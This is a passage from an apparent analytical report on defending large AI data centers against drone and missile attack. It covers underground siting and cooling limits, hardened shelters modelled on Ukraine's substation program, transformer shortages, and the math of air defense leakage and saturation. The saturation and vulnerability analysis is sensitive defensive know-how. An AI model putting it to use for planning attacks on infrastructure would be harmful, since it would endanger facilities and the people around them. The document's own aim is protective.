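Moving this much water through rock is possible. A tunnel four meters across could carry 24 cubic meters a second if the water moved at two meters a second, and a second tunnel would bring cool water in. The Dinorwig power station in Wales, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, has about 1.7 gigawatts of turbines inside a mountain and can pass well over ten times as much water. But Dinorwig has a lake at each end of its tunnels. A data center without a lake, a large river or the sea nearby needs cooling equipment in the open air.

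Air cooling is impractical inside the tunnels. Removing a gigawatt of heat with air that warms by 10°C takes about 83,000 cubic meters of air a second, which needs an opening larger than a soccer field even at 10 meters a second. A cooling tower avoids this problem by evaporating water, and it uses only about 0.4 cubic meters of water a second for the same heat. But the tower has to stand outside, where a drone can hit it.

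The rock around an underground data center can't absorb its heat for long. If an operator keeps a tunnel wall 20°C warmer than the rock behind it, typical hard rock will absorb only about five watts per square meter after a year, because the rock nearest the wall has already warmed. At that rate, absorbing a gigawatt would take around 200 square kilometers of wall. Cold rock does help cool small data centers in cool mines, which may be why some owners describe it as natural cooling, but it would make almost no difference at a large AI site.

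An underground reservoir can cool the whole site for hours, but not through a long war. A cavern 100 meters long, wide and high holds a million cubic meters of water, roughly three times the volume of the hall for the racks if that hall had a ceiling eight meters high. The water would absorb a gigawatt for about 12 hours while warming by 10°C, or for about a day and a half while warming by 30°C. Melting ice absorbs about eight times as much heat per ton as water warming by 10°C, but the operator would have to make the ice in advance. The reservoir would give the operator time to save the work and shut down properly, or to run a tenth of the chips for five days while crews repaired the pumps.

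Several separate heat outlets offer more lasting protection. Suppose a site has four, each able to carry half the heat and each with a 70 percent chance of surviving an attack. The site then has about a 92 percent chance of keeping at least two, enough for full operation, and a more than 99 percent chance of keeping at least one, enough for half. With a single outlet, its chance of staying in operation would be only 70 percent. These figures assume that the outlets fail independently, but an attacker with enough weapons could target all four, and outlets that share a pumping station can fail together. The owner also has to pay for twice the capacity the site needs. The outlets are hard to hide, since infrared satellites can detect large amounts of warm water or air.

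An owner may decide to protect only the chips and accept that the cooling will fail. Chillers cost far less than the servers they cool, and an operator can store spares elsewhere. Iran seems to have reasoned this way at Natanz after the 2025 strikes. It scattered at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably to keep another attack from destroying equipment it would struggle to replace. A data center built this way would shut down in an attack but could restart with its most expensive equipment intact once crews reconnected it.

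### Existing underground data centers

The best-known underground data center is Pionen, which the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs in a 1943 civil defense shelter about 30 meters below Stockholm. It is famous for its waterfalls and greenery, and for hosting WikiLeaks. It is tiny and had cooling for only about 1.5 megawatts when it opened. Bahnhof is now converting a second wartime bunker in Gothenburg.

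Newer sites are larger but still far from a gigawatt. Lefdal, in a former mine on Norway's west coast, takes its cooling water from a fjord, and its operator has advertised room for more than 200 megawatts. The Chinese company Tencent dug tunnels into hills in Guizhou province with space for about 300,000 servers. If each server used 300 to 500 watts, the site would need 90 to 150 megawatts. Oracle opened a data center about 50 meters below Jerusalem in 2021 to keep its cloud running if missiles hit the city. The data center has about 14,000 square meters of floor space, which suggests a few tens of megawatts at most.

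In June 2026, a data center called Intacture opened 100 meters down in a working mine in the Italian Alps. It cost €50 million ($58 million), according to ServerNews. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, buildings, power and cooling for AI data centers cost about $12 million per megawatt, so that sum might pay for around five megawatts.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 is about six times the advertised size of Lefdal and more than 800 times the size of Pionen. The small sites mostly protect data and essential services, which do not need much power. Lefdal is the closest model for a large AI site because it has cold seawater next to the mine. Owners who want to copy it will also need cold seawater nearby.

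In October 2026, a company called The Renaissance System presented a more ambitious design, which would put up to 1,000 megawatts of computing beneath 30 acres of land without using the grid or city water. *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio 2026) reports that the company hopes to sign its first deals in Virginia in 2027. The company is selling the design partly as a way around local objections to large, noisy buildings. Nobody has built one, and the compact layout looks difficult to cool. At full capacity, the site would have to shed about 8 kilowatts of heat per square meter, or eight times the strength of full sunlight.

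The US military is interested in much smaller underground AI data centers. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) describes a truck-mounted drilling rig that two companies want to use to bury them quickly. Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026) reports that the UAE is considering some underground construction for its planned five-gigawatt AI project.

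### Cost and construction time

Published estimates of the cost of burial seem to differ enormously. Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, gives the lower estimate in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). He estimates that a new nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost of building above ground, and take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. A shelter the size of a city block might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers, but most of his clients want something smaller.

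The higher estimate comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which introduced the idea of MAIM. It estimates that if a state buried the world's largest supercomputer deep enough to survive hypersonic missiles, construction would take up to three to five times as long as for a standard data center, and total spending would reach "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. The paper gives no derivation for either figure.

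Much of the difference in cost arises because the figures include different things. Hall's figure covers the concrete shell. At $2,000 per square foot, a shell with 40,000 square meters for the racks of a gigawatt site would cost about $860 million. Even if transformers, pumps and corridors tripled the floor area, the shell would cost $2.6 billion, or about 7 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt data center above ground.

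The figure from *Superintelligence Strategy* covers the whole project, including the chips. A gigawatt site costs $38 billion, of which $12 billion is for everything except servers and networking. If burial doubled that $12 billion, the site would cost $50 billion, and a six-gigawatt project would cost $300 billion, compared with $228 billion above ground. "Several hundreds of billions" is therefore plausible for a very large site, but most of the money would buy chips that the owner would need anyway. A single gigawatt would cost $300 billion only if burial made everything except the servers and networking about 23 times as expensive.

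Neither estimate fits a frontier site very well. Hall sells bunkers, so he has an incentive to make burial look affordable. The cheapest facility his firm had priced was an existing one of 54,000 square feet, for $45 million. That is about an eighth of the area the racks of a gigawatt site would fill, and the same floor area that CSIS's *What Operation Midnight Hammer Means for the Future of Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions* gives for Fordow. His price per square foot is a reasonable starting point for a shallow hall with its cooling outside, but it is too low for one that also needs water tunnels, protected outlets and a reservoir. Hendrycks and his co-authors have the opposite bias, since they argue that states should accept that their AI projects are vulnerable, and that argument is stronger if burial is impractical.

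Their estimate of construction time seems closer for a deep site. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build above ground, so three to five times as long would be six to ten years. Dinorwig took about ten. Several crews working from different entrances could go faster, and reusing a mine could save years if there were one in the right place. For a shallow bunker, workers can dig the pits for many halls at once, so Hall's estimate of three years or a little more may be realistic.

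The delay may matter more to an AI company than the price. A builder can avoid leaving $26 billion of hardware idle by waiting to buy the chips until the hall is ready, but by then a rival who builds above ground will have been using its chips for years. A long construction period also gives an enemy more time for sabotage.

### Expansion and new chips

An underground site is hard to enlarge. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would be "prohibitively difficult" to refit one for ten times as many chips, and Jones also reports that burial complicates maintenance and expansion. To expand underground, a company has to blast new rock close to running servers, which causes vibration and dust, and then find more cooling water, whereas above ground it can put up another building next door.

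Replacing chips is easier, as long as the new ones use about the same power. Racks can go in and out through any tunnel wide enough for a truck. But each generation of chips has tended to draw more power per rack, so the cables and water tunnels may reach their limit while the hall still has floor space. These are hard to enlarge because they run through solid rock. An owner can dig wider tunnels and extra caverns at the start, but then has to pay for them years before they are useful, and may guess wrong about what future chips need.

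Long construction is especially risky for a company that wants the largest site, because the largest sites keep getting bigger. If their size kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about 12-fold in three years and 64-fold in five. That pace probably can't last five years, given how much power it would take, but even much slower growth would leave a one-gigawatt tunnel well behind the largest sites by the time it opened.

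Burial makes more sense for work that doesn't have to keep up with the largest sites. For example, a government might want to keep one AI model running for its armed forces during a war. A 20-megawatt site could run up to 200 current racks, or about 14,000 chips, and would need only about half a cubic meter of cooling water a second at the same 10°C rise. Several existing mines and shelters could supply that much water.

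## Hardened surface buildings and backup power and cooling

Most AI data centers will stay above ground, because burial takes years and makes heat much harder to remove. Their owners can still strengthen the buildings, shield outdoor equipment and keep spares. The UAE seems to be doing this for the parts of its five-gigawatt AI project that it does not bury. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the new design will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters, which reported the story, could not determine the cost of the changes.

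Existing data center security is mostly designed to stop people and vehicles. Security consultant John Bekisz told Jones that operators install blast-proof windows, reinforced doors and vehicle barriers to protect against car bombs and smuggled explosives. He said missiles had "not been the top priority."

### Concrete, screens and distance

An exploding drone does most of its damage through blast and fragments. Reinforced concrete resists both because its mass stops the fragments and its steel bars hold it together as the blast bends it. A hard enough hit can still knock chunks off the inner face, so builders sometimes add a steel lining to catch them.

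Distance from the explosion helps too. The cube-root rule for underground explosions also works roughly in air, so a wall that survives a 50-kilogram warhead at 5 meters should survive a 400-kilogram one at about 10 meters. Blast pressure falls steeply over the first few meters, so a screen in front of a wall can protect it by making a drone explode early, which leaves the wall facing a much weaker blast.

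Steel mesh cages work in a similar way and let air through, so they suit chillers and generators that would overheat inside a concrete box. Ernst's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* recommends tensioned cables over cooling equipment, mesh over generators and concrete around critical power equipment. It also argues, surely correctly but without citing tests, that a drone exploding 20 feet from a cooling unit does far less harm than one that hits it. Light netting can catch a small quadcopter but would barely slow a 200-kilogram Shahed.

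Freestanding blast walls protect equipment from fragments and car bombs at ground level. They do little against a drone diving from above, and a strong blast wave can pass over the top.

Owners can also leave wide gaps between halls and give each hall its own power and cooling. If a missile destroys one of ten halls, the company loses a tenth of its chips, and the fire is less likely to spread. Firefighters can cut the power to one building without shutting down the rest. The gaps require longer and more expensive network links.

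None of these measures reliably stops a heavy missile. A large cruise missile may break through the roof before it explodes. A thicker roof would help, but half a meter of concrete weighs about 1.2 tons per square meter, far more than an ordinary data center roof can carry. Most existing buildings would need a second structure built around them.

### What air forces pay for shelters

Air forces have protected expensive equipment on the surface for decades. A hardened aircraft shelter is a thick concrete arch with heavy doors, usually for one or two planes. After mortar and rocket attacks destroyed aircraft in Vietnam, the US Air Force built 373 shelters there between 1968 and 1970 and found them effective, according to the defense journal War on the Rocks. The United States and its allies had built roughly 1,000 by the end of the Cold War.

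China has built far more aircraft shelters than the United States in recent years. Walton and Shugart's *Concrete Sky*, a 2025 Hudson Institute study, counts more than 3,000 Chinese shelters, including lighter ones that mainly hide a plane. That is more than twice as many as in the early 2010s. Within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, China has more than 650 hardened shelters and almost 2,000 lighter ones. In the same area, excluding South Korea, the US military has added two hardened shelters and 41 lighter ones since the early 2010s. A letter quoted in TWZ's *Does the U.S. need to be building hardened aircraft shelters* gives a figure of 22 new hardened US shelters over a decade, but that includes South Korea.

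Walton and Shugart criticize the Pentagon for planning to leave its new B-21 bombers without hardened shelters. A shelter would cost about $30 million and a bomber more than $600 million, so sheltering each bomber would add at most 5 percent to its cost. They also cite RAND analysts who found that robust passive defenses are the most cost-effective way to make air bases more resilient.

The comparison looks even better for a data center. If a B-21 shelter has a floor of about 2,000 square meters, a guess based on the likely size of the aircraft, 20 of them would cover the 40,000 square meters that a gigawatt of racks needs. They would cost $600 million, less than 2 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole site. But a data center hall depends on power and cooling equipment, most of which would still be outside the shelters. Shelters also don't stop every weapon. In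 1991, American-led forces broke into hundreds of Iraqi shelters with guided bombs.

### The power supply, step by step

A large site usually takes grid power over two lines, ideally from different substations. The lines run for many kilometers through open country. *Повністю захистити ЛЕП неможливо* (Kurylenko 2026), an interview with a Ukrainian power engineer, concludes that nobody can completely protect power lines and that Ukraine should build a grid that recovers easily.

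On-site gas turbines can keep a facility running without the grid, but they need a pipeline, because few sites can store enough gas to run for long without one. The turbines are also hard to shield. Serhii Sukhomlyn, who heads Ukraine's Restoration Agency, thinks covering one large thermal power plant would take about five years and tens of billions of hryvnias (hundreds of millions of dollars), so Ukrainian companies cover only the most important parts. A gas plant for an AI campus could be as large.

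The batteries that supply power until the diesel generators start need to store about 170 megawatt-hours to provide a gigawatt for ten minutes. Generators supplying a gigawatt burn around 250,000 liters of fuel an hour, or 200 tanker trucks a day. Storing enough for two days would take 12 million liters, and the tanks would be a fire hazard. During a long outage, an operator would do better to run only the most important tenth of the chips.

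A site that loses its main transformers may have two working grid lines and still be unable to use either.

### Why backups fail together

N+1 is a cheaper alternative to full duplication (2N). The owner installs one more unit than the N needed to carry the full load. Suppose a hall needs ten generators and each has a 99 percent chance of starting. With exactly ten, the chance that all start is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. An eleventh raises the chance that at least ten start to 99.5 percent. With two separate sets of ten, the chance that at least one full set starts is 99.1 percent, which is the relevant figure if the operator can't combine generators from both.

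Against ordinary breakdowns, N+1 can protect a site as well as 2N for little more than half the price. But an explosion may burn all eleven generators in one yard, while it probably won't destroy two sets at opposite ends of a campus. For a site that may come under attack, 2N is worth the extra money only if the owner keeps the two sets apart, with separate fuel tanks, cables and controls.

The same problem affects grid lines. Suppose a site has two, each down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 1 percent of 1 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

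Now suppose both lines come from the same substation, and that it causes half of each line's downtime. If *p* is the share of time that one line is down and *β* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then

share of time both are down ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.5, both lines are down about 0.5 percent of the time, or 44 hours a year. That is 50 times as long as if they failed independently, because they share a substation. Even if the substation causes only 5 percent of each line's downtime, both lines are down for about five hours a year, nearly six times the independent figure. The same formula applies to two gas plants on one fuel line.

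The 1 percent figure is also of little use in a war, because an attacker can strike both lines on the same night and strike them again after crews have repaired them. A better test is what the site could still do after losing everything in one place.

### Cooling

Cooling needs backups for the same reasons, and they must take over faster. If a loop holding 100 liters of water per 100-kilowatt rack stops removing heat, the water warms by 20°C in about 84 seconds. That leaves little time for a diesel generator to start, so operators often put the pumps on batteries.

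Two cooling plants that each fail 1 percent of the time will both be down at once 0.01 percent of the time if their failures are independent. Their failures are not independent if one electrical panel powers both sets of pumps, or if both plants depend on the same water main. Water for cooling towers is easier to store than natural gas, and closed systems that cool with fans use very little water.

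A site normally has many chillers, so losing a few has a limited effect. The cooling system is sized for the hottest day of the year, so if an attack destroys a fifth of the chillers on a mild day, the operator may need to shut down few chips or none. It is therefore reasonable to put cheap mesh over chillers and use concrete to protect transformers, which are fewer and much harder to replace.

### Ukraine's protected substations

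Ukraine has tested surface protection more than any other country. Russia began mass attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, and that December the Ukrainian government ordered standard designs for protecting the most important substations. By the summer of 2023 it had settled on three levels of protection and assigned 22 substations to the Restoration Agency and 63 to Ukrenergo, the state grid operator.

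| Level | Design | What it should stop | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sandbags and gabions (wire baskets of stone or sand) around equipment | Fragments | Quick to install, but open from above |
| Second | A reinforced concrete structure around each main transformer | Direct hits by drones, and missile fragments | Widely built, with few known failures |
| Third | A much larger permanent structure | Direct hits by individual missiles | None complete by October 2025 |

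A substation can cover several dozen hectares, so the second and third levels protect only its large transformers. The most detailed account of the program is *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news outlet Business Censor. It puts the second-level contracts, for protection against drones, at 19.3 billion hryvnias (about $460 million) for the agency's 22 substations. The third-level contracts, for protection against missiles, came to 98.3 billion hryvnias ($2.3 billion) for the same number of substations, about five times as much.

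Foreign partners would not pay for the third level until someone had shown that it worked, and work had stopped at most sites by the summer of 2024. In UNN's *The construction of the third level of protection has begun*, Denys Shmyhal, who now runs the energy ministry, called the third level an experiment that Ukraine would finish at only one or two substations. The structures were 10 to 56 percent complete in late 2025. The agency had spent about 16 billion hryvnias on them in 2023 and 2025 alone, more than twice its spending on the second level in those years.

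The second level is much cheaper. Ukrenergo paid an average of up to 120 million hryvnias (a little under $3 million) per transformer, while the agency's contracts ran from 200 million to 500 million hryvnias. A parliamentary commission judged that Ukrenergo's prices were in line with the market and the agency's were three to four times too high.

A 2025 audit by Ukraine's Accounting Chamber also found serious problems with the agency's project. It reports that by the end of 2024 the drone defenses had reached less than three quarters of their planned readiness, and the missile defenses less than one quarter. The agency had started without working out what staff, money and materials it needed or what results it had to achieve. The auditors also found inflated contract prices. Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine’s energy facilities is incomplete* adds that neither the agency nor its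 contractors had relevant experience. By the summer of 2026, the agency and its regional offices had carried out four of the ten tracked recommendations and started on the other six, according to the Accounting Chamber's follow-up.

Corruption may have caused some of the delay. Anti-corruption investigators released recordings from 2025 in which people discuss kickbacks of 10 to 15 percent on contracts to protect nuclear plants. *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026) reports that the substations serving those plants were still largely unprotected in August 2026. Ukrenergo blamed its own delays on new military data that forced design changes, and on the emergency service, which did not agree to a single list of requirements until August 2024.

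Delays in building shelters could be expensive. Oleksii Kucherenko, the member of parliament who headed the commission, described a substation that lost a transformer worth about $7 million while only gabions protected it. Builders had started its concrete shelter two years earlier, but officials had postponed the completion date eight times, according to Komersant Ukrainian.

### How the shelters performed

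Finished second-level shelters have mostly protected the transformers inside. By October 2025, the commission knew of only one case in which a missile had penetrated a finished shelter and destroyed its transformer. Russia destroyed several other transformers in unfinished shelters. Shmyhal later said that almost every shelter had withstood the drones that hit it, up to 20 in some cases, and that some had also survived missiles, according to UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*.

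The newest figures date from October 30, 2026, when Shmyhal told parliament that Russia had struck energy sites more than 350 times since September. The attacks damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment, of which Ukraine lost about 350, according to h.ua's *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026). By then, 235 transformers had second-level protection. Shmyhal thought the most effective designs were those with a rigid screen that sets off the weapon early. He said a ballistic missile had hit a protected site only once in the previous six months, and repeated this to foreign ambassadors a few days later (Ukrinform, 2026).

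That last figure is weak evidence of how well a shelter resists a ballistic missile, because it is a count of hits, not of what survived them. It may also be low because Russia aims elsewhere. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament from the governing party, told Radio NV that Russian forces no longer try to break the concrete and instead hit transformers protected only by gabions. Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) quotes him as saying that one third of Ukrenergo's transformers are inside concrete.

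Nahorniak's figure is hard to reconcile with the official ones. Ukrenergo's chief executive claimed in late 2025 that half its transformer equipment already had concrete shelters. If each of the company's 84 substations has two or three large transformers, one third of them would be roughly 55 to 85, far fewer than Shmyhal's 235. Shmyhal may also be counting shelters at regional grid companies, railways and power plants. In March 2026 Ukraine began a new round of contracts worth 24.3 billion hryvnias to protect 250 substations, transformers and small power units, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine has classified the prices for the protection of energy facilities* (2026). Focus's *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (2026) reports that by mid-November builders had not finished any of the 26 shelters planned for the Kyiv region.

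Protecting the transformers also left the rest of the substation exposed. On November 24, Ukrenergo board member Ivan Yuryk said that Russia had turned to cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and damage switches, relays and measuring equipment. Crews can often repair missile and drone damage in two or three hours if no second strike follows, but cluster damage takes much longer, according to DSnews's *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях* (2026). Ukrenergo has begun building "Level II-plus" shelters that also cover a substation's main control points. It has also put relay equipment underground, but Nahorniak counts only three such buildings and thinks each of the 84 substations needs one.

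A shelter costing about $3 million can protect a transformer from repeated drone attacks, which is the most useful result for data centers. An AI campus has an easier task than Ukrenergo because it has only one site to protect and can put its switches and relays indoors from the start. A company may also build faster than a government agency, but it will compete for the same specialists. Yuryk named Ukraine's two main bottlenecks as the supply of high-voltage equipment and a shortage of contractors for protection and repair work.

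### Waiting for transformers and turbines

A large power transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build it to order. In a Wood Mackenzie survey from the second quarter of 2025, the average American buyer waited 128 weeks for one, and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. A data center building takes about two years to construct, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), so a company could rebuild a destroyed hall before it received a new transformer.

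Waits have not become much shorter since then. In November 2026, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that an order could take more than three years. PwC analysts put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to Dunlop's *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (2026). New factories should open around 2028, but the United States imports about 80 percent of its large transformers and has only one producer of the special steel in their cores, as Wallstreetcn's *美国电网设备短缺加剧* (2026) reports.

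Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030, according to Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports that data centers could account for up to two thirds of the transformer shortfall, and that a trade disruption could raise the shortfall to 25 percent. A war that damaged data centers might well disrupt trade too.

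Gas turbines take even longer. By July 2026, GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). New orders had slowed somewhat by November but remained strong. An operator that lost its turbines might have to depend on the grid for years.

### Spares and shelters

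These waits can make a stored spare more valuable than a shelter. Suppose a gigawatt site has four main transformers and needs all of them. If an attack destroys one and the replacement takes 128 weeks, the site loses a quarter of its capacity for that time, or the equivalent of 32 weeks of full operation. If the owner can install a stored spare in six weeks, the loss falls to 1.5 weeks. A shelter that halves the chance of losing the transformer cuts the expected loss only to 16 weeks.

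The spare is also cheap compared with the chips that would otherwise stand idle. A quarter of the servers and networking in a gigawatt site costs about $6.5 billion. Even if a transformer for an American data center cost three times as much as the $7 million one in Ukraine, the spare would add only about 0.3 percent to that sum. The spare has to match the site's voltage, and the owner has to store it far enough away that the same attack can't destroy it but close enough to move it by road or rail. Companies that choose the same model for several sites could share a few spares across those sites.

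Spares work less well against an enemy who keeps attacking, because each one replaces only one transformer and, if unprotected, is as easy to destroy as the original. Korrespondent.net's *Вирва розміром з будинок* (2026) reports that in November 2026, repeat strikes in Ukraine were destroying equipment before crews had finished repairing it. An owner who expects a long campaign also needs concrete shelters to protect the spares.

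In Ukraine, Shmyhal credits shelters, about 20,000 repair workers and more than 8,000 tons of equipment from regional stores with cutting repair times from months to days. Since 2022, Ukrenergo has used loans and more than €1 billion in donations mostly to build up its emergency stock of equipment. Most regional grid companies have very little in reserve. Their smaller transformers are easier to replace, but that helps little if a company has no spares.

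Small parts can also delay repairs. Buyers wait about two years for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current into a transformer, according to *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026). A site could lose power for lack of a bushing even if concrete had protected the transformer itself. Pumps, valves, switches and control equipment are cheaper than bushings, so an owner with a limited budget could stock them first.

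## Air defense around a site

Air defense can protect the cooling equipment, cables and substations that owners can't easily put inside concrete. But it has to keep working as long as the attacks continue, and in 2026 the Gulf states and Ukraine ran short of interceptor missiles.

### From detection to a second shot

To stop a drone or missile, the defender has to detect it, identify it, decide how to respond, engage it and assess whether the shot worked.

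Detection is hardest when the weapon flies low. Radar works in most weather but needs a clear line of sight, which hills and buildings can block. Microphones are a cheap way to detect a drone's engine but work badly in noisy places, probably including the area around a large row of chillers. Cameras can confirm what an object is in clear weather. Ernst recommends combining several kinds of sensor at higher-risk sites. Sensors are also targets. Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026) quotes Andreas Krieg of King's College London, who says Iran hit early-warning radars in the Gulf early in the war, which made it easier for some drones to get through.

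Mistakes in identification can be deadly. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters in a sky crowded with drones, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. In peacetime, guards must instead pick out the rare threat among unknown drones that are almost all harmless. American power plants reported more than 13,000 unauthorized drone flights in 2024, by Ernst's figures, and presumably hardly any were attacks.

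The time a commander has to decide depends on the incoming weapon's speed. A Shahed flying at 185 kilometers an hour takes about 16 minutes to cover 50 kilometers, and a jet-powered drone at 500 kilometers an hour takes six. A ballistic missile coming down at two kilometers a second covers the same distance in 25 seconds. Before the weapon arrives, the commander has to choose what to stop it with, make sure no friendly aircraft is in the way and, ideally, consider where the debris will fall.

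A crew facing a slow drone can fire one interceptor, check whether it hit, and fire again only if it missed. There is rarely time for that check with a ballistic missile, so crews often fire two interceptors at once.

### The layers and what they cost

No single weapon is both cheap enough to use against drones and fast enough to stop ballistic missiles. Air forces therefore combine several layers of defense and try to save expensive interceptors for targets that nothing else can stop.

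| Layer | What it can stop | Cost per shot | Cost of a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drones that need satellite navigation or a radio link | Almost nothing | Tens of thousands of dollars to several million |
| Guns | Drones and some cruise missiles within a few kilometers | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per burst | About €90 million for a modern radar-guided system, far less for machine guns on trucks |
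| Interceptor drones | Propeller-driven drones and, with newer models, some jet drones | $2,000 to $4,000 | Mostly the cost of radar and crews |
| Lasers | Small drones at short range in clear weather | About £10 ($13) | Few in service, so no settled price |
| Short- and medium-range missiles | Drones, cruise missiles and aircraft | Roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million | About €140 million for a German IRIS-T battery |
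| Patriot | Ballistic missiles and everything slower | About $3.9 million | About $1.1 billion with its missiles |

The system prices are rough, and those for guns, IRIS-T and Patriot date from 2022 and 2023, so new orders probably cost more. The price per Patriot shot is for a PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor in service, and comes from Small Wars Journal (2026). The price range for smaller missiles comes from PIR Center (2026), which lists the AIM-9X at $500,000 to $800,000 and the AIM-120 at $1 million to $1.5 million. Emirati fighter jets fire both missiles at drones, and some ground launchers can use them too. THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot, cost more than $12 million each.

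Jamming is cheap but increasingly unreliable. According to CSIS, debris found in the UAE appears to come from a Russian-made drone with a navigation system designed to resist jamming. Lasers cost less per shot than any other defense except jamming, but clouds and dust weaken the beam, and a laser has to stay on one target for several seconds before moving to the next.

Jammers, guns and interceptor drones mainly provide point defense, so each large campus needs its own. Fighters and longer-range missiles can protect a region. Against ballistic missiles, a Patriot battery covers a few tens of kilometers, which is enough for any campus and the city next to it. A battery costs $1.1 billion, which would add about 3 percent to the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt data center. Getting interceptors for the battery would be much harder than funding it.

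### Leakage

Even a very good defense lets some weapons through if the attacker sends enough. Suppose a site stops each drone with a probability of 90 percent. If 20 drones come, the defender should expect two leakers, and the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

With a second layer that also stops 90 percent of the drones it faces, each drone has a 1 percent chance of getting through. In a 20-drone attack, the expected number that get through falls to 0.2, and the chance that at least one does falls to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. To bring that chance below 10 percent, the site would have to stop about 99.5 percent of drones.

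As with backup power, the layers may fail together, because they often depend on the same radar. If the radar misses 5 percent of drones, neither layer can shoot at those drones, and overall leakage rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. The chance that at least one of the 20 attacking drones gets through is then 71 percent. A separate sensor that detects the drones the radar misses would reduce leakage much more than another gun would.

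Separate halls, mesh and concrete reduce the damage from each weapon that gets through. This makes air defense more useful, because it no longer has to stop every one.

### Saturation

The 90 percent figure holds only until the defender runs out of interceptors. Suppose a site has 40 interceptor drones, each with a 70 percent chance of success, and the crew sends two at every target. That stops 91 percent of the targets, so an attack by 20 drones uses up the entire stock and about 1.8 get through. If 40 drones attack instead, the last 20 meet no interceptors and about 22 get through in total, twelve times as many.

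In general, if *n* drones attack, the site can engage *C* of them, and it stops each one it engages with probability *p*, then

expected leakers = (1 − *p*) × min(*n*, *C*) + max(0, *n* − *C*)

The crew can stop more drones by firing only one interceptor at each of the 40, which would let through 12 on average instead of 22. If it has time to see whether the first interceptor hit before firing a second, it uses an average of 1.3 per drone, so the same stock is enough for about 30 drones, with a 91 percent chance of stopping each one.

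Time also limits how many drones a site can engage. A gun that reaches four kilometers has a Shahed in range for about 80 seconds. If the gun needs 20 seconds for each target, it can engage only four drones that arrive together, however much ammunition it has.

Iran's opening attack was large enough to strain the defenses. CSIS counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on March 1, the day drones hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE, and between 190 and 392 weapons a day for the following week. It interprets the first wave as an attempt to saturate the defenses and the lower rate afterward as one Iran could sustain.

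### Cost exchange and the value of the target

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. Common estimates put a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000. If it costs $35,000, a defender who shoots it down with one PAC-3 MSE spends about 111 times as much as the attacker. Interceptor drones can bring the ratio below one. Ukrainian officials report that they succeed more than 60 percent of the time, so if each drone costs $3,000, shooting down a Shahed costs about $5,000 on average, a seventh of its price.

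An interceptor that costs far more than the drone it destroys can still save the site's owner money. If a drone has a 30 percent chance of hitting something important, and a hit would cost $100 million in repairs and lost computing (less than 0.3 percent of the price of a gigawatt site), the expected loss is $30 million. A $3.9 million Patriot missile that stops the drone nine times out of ten reduces that expected loss by $27 million.

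In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. He overstates what one such drone can destroy, but he is right that the owner's possible loss matters more than the drone's price.

The ratio becomes important over a long campaign. An attacker can buy 1,000 Shaheds for $35 million. Stopping them with Patriots would cost at least $3.9 billion and use more than a year and a half of production at the 2025 rate, while interceptor drones could do it for around $5 million. A defender who uses Patriots on drones may also have none left for ballistic missiles that arrive later. RUSI suggests that Iran struck data centers partly to deplete air defense stocks.

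### Interception rates in the Gulf and Ukraine

Nearly all published interception rates come from the defenders, who have reasons to report good results. Gulf defense ministries published the early counts that Reuters (2026) collected on March 3. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, combines interceptions announced by the air force with launches estimated by an independent group, Frontline Data Lab.

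| Place and period (2026) | Weapon | Stopped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, to March 8 | Drones | 1,342 of 1,422 (94%) | UAE defense ministry |
| UAE, to March 3 | Ballistic missiles | 172 of 186 (92%) | UAE defense ministry |
| Qatar, to March 3 | Drones | 24 of 39 (62%) | Qatari defense ministry |
| Qatar, to March 3 | Ballistic missiles | 98 of 101 (97%) | Qatari defense ministry |
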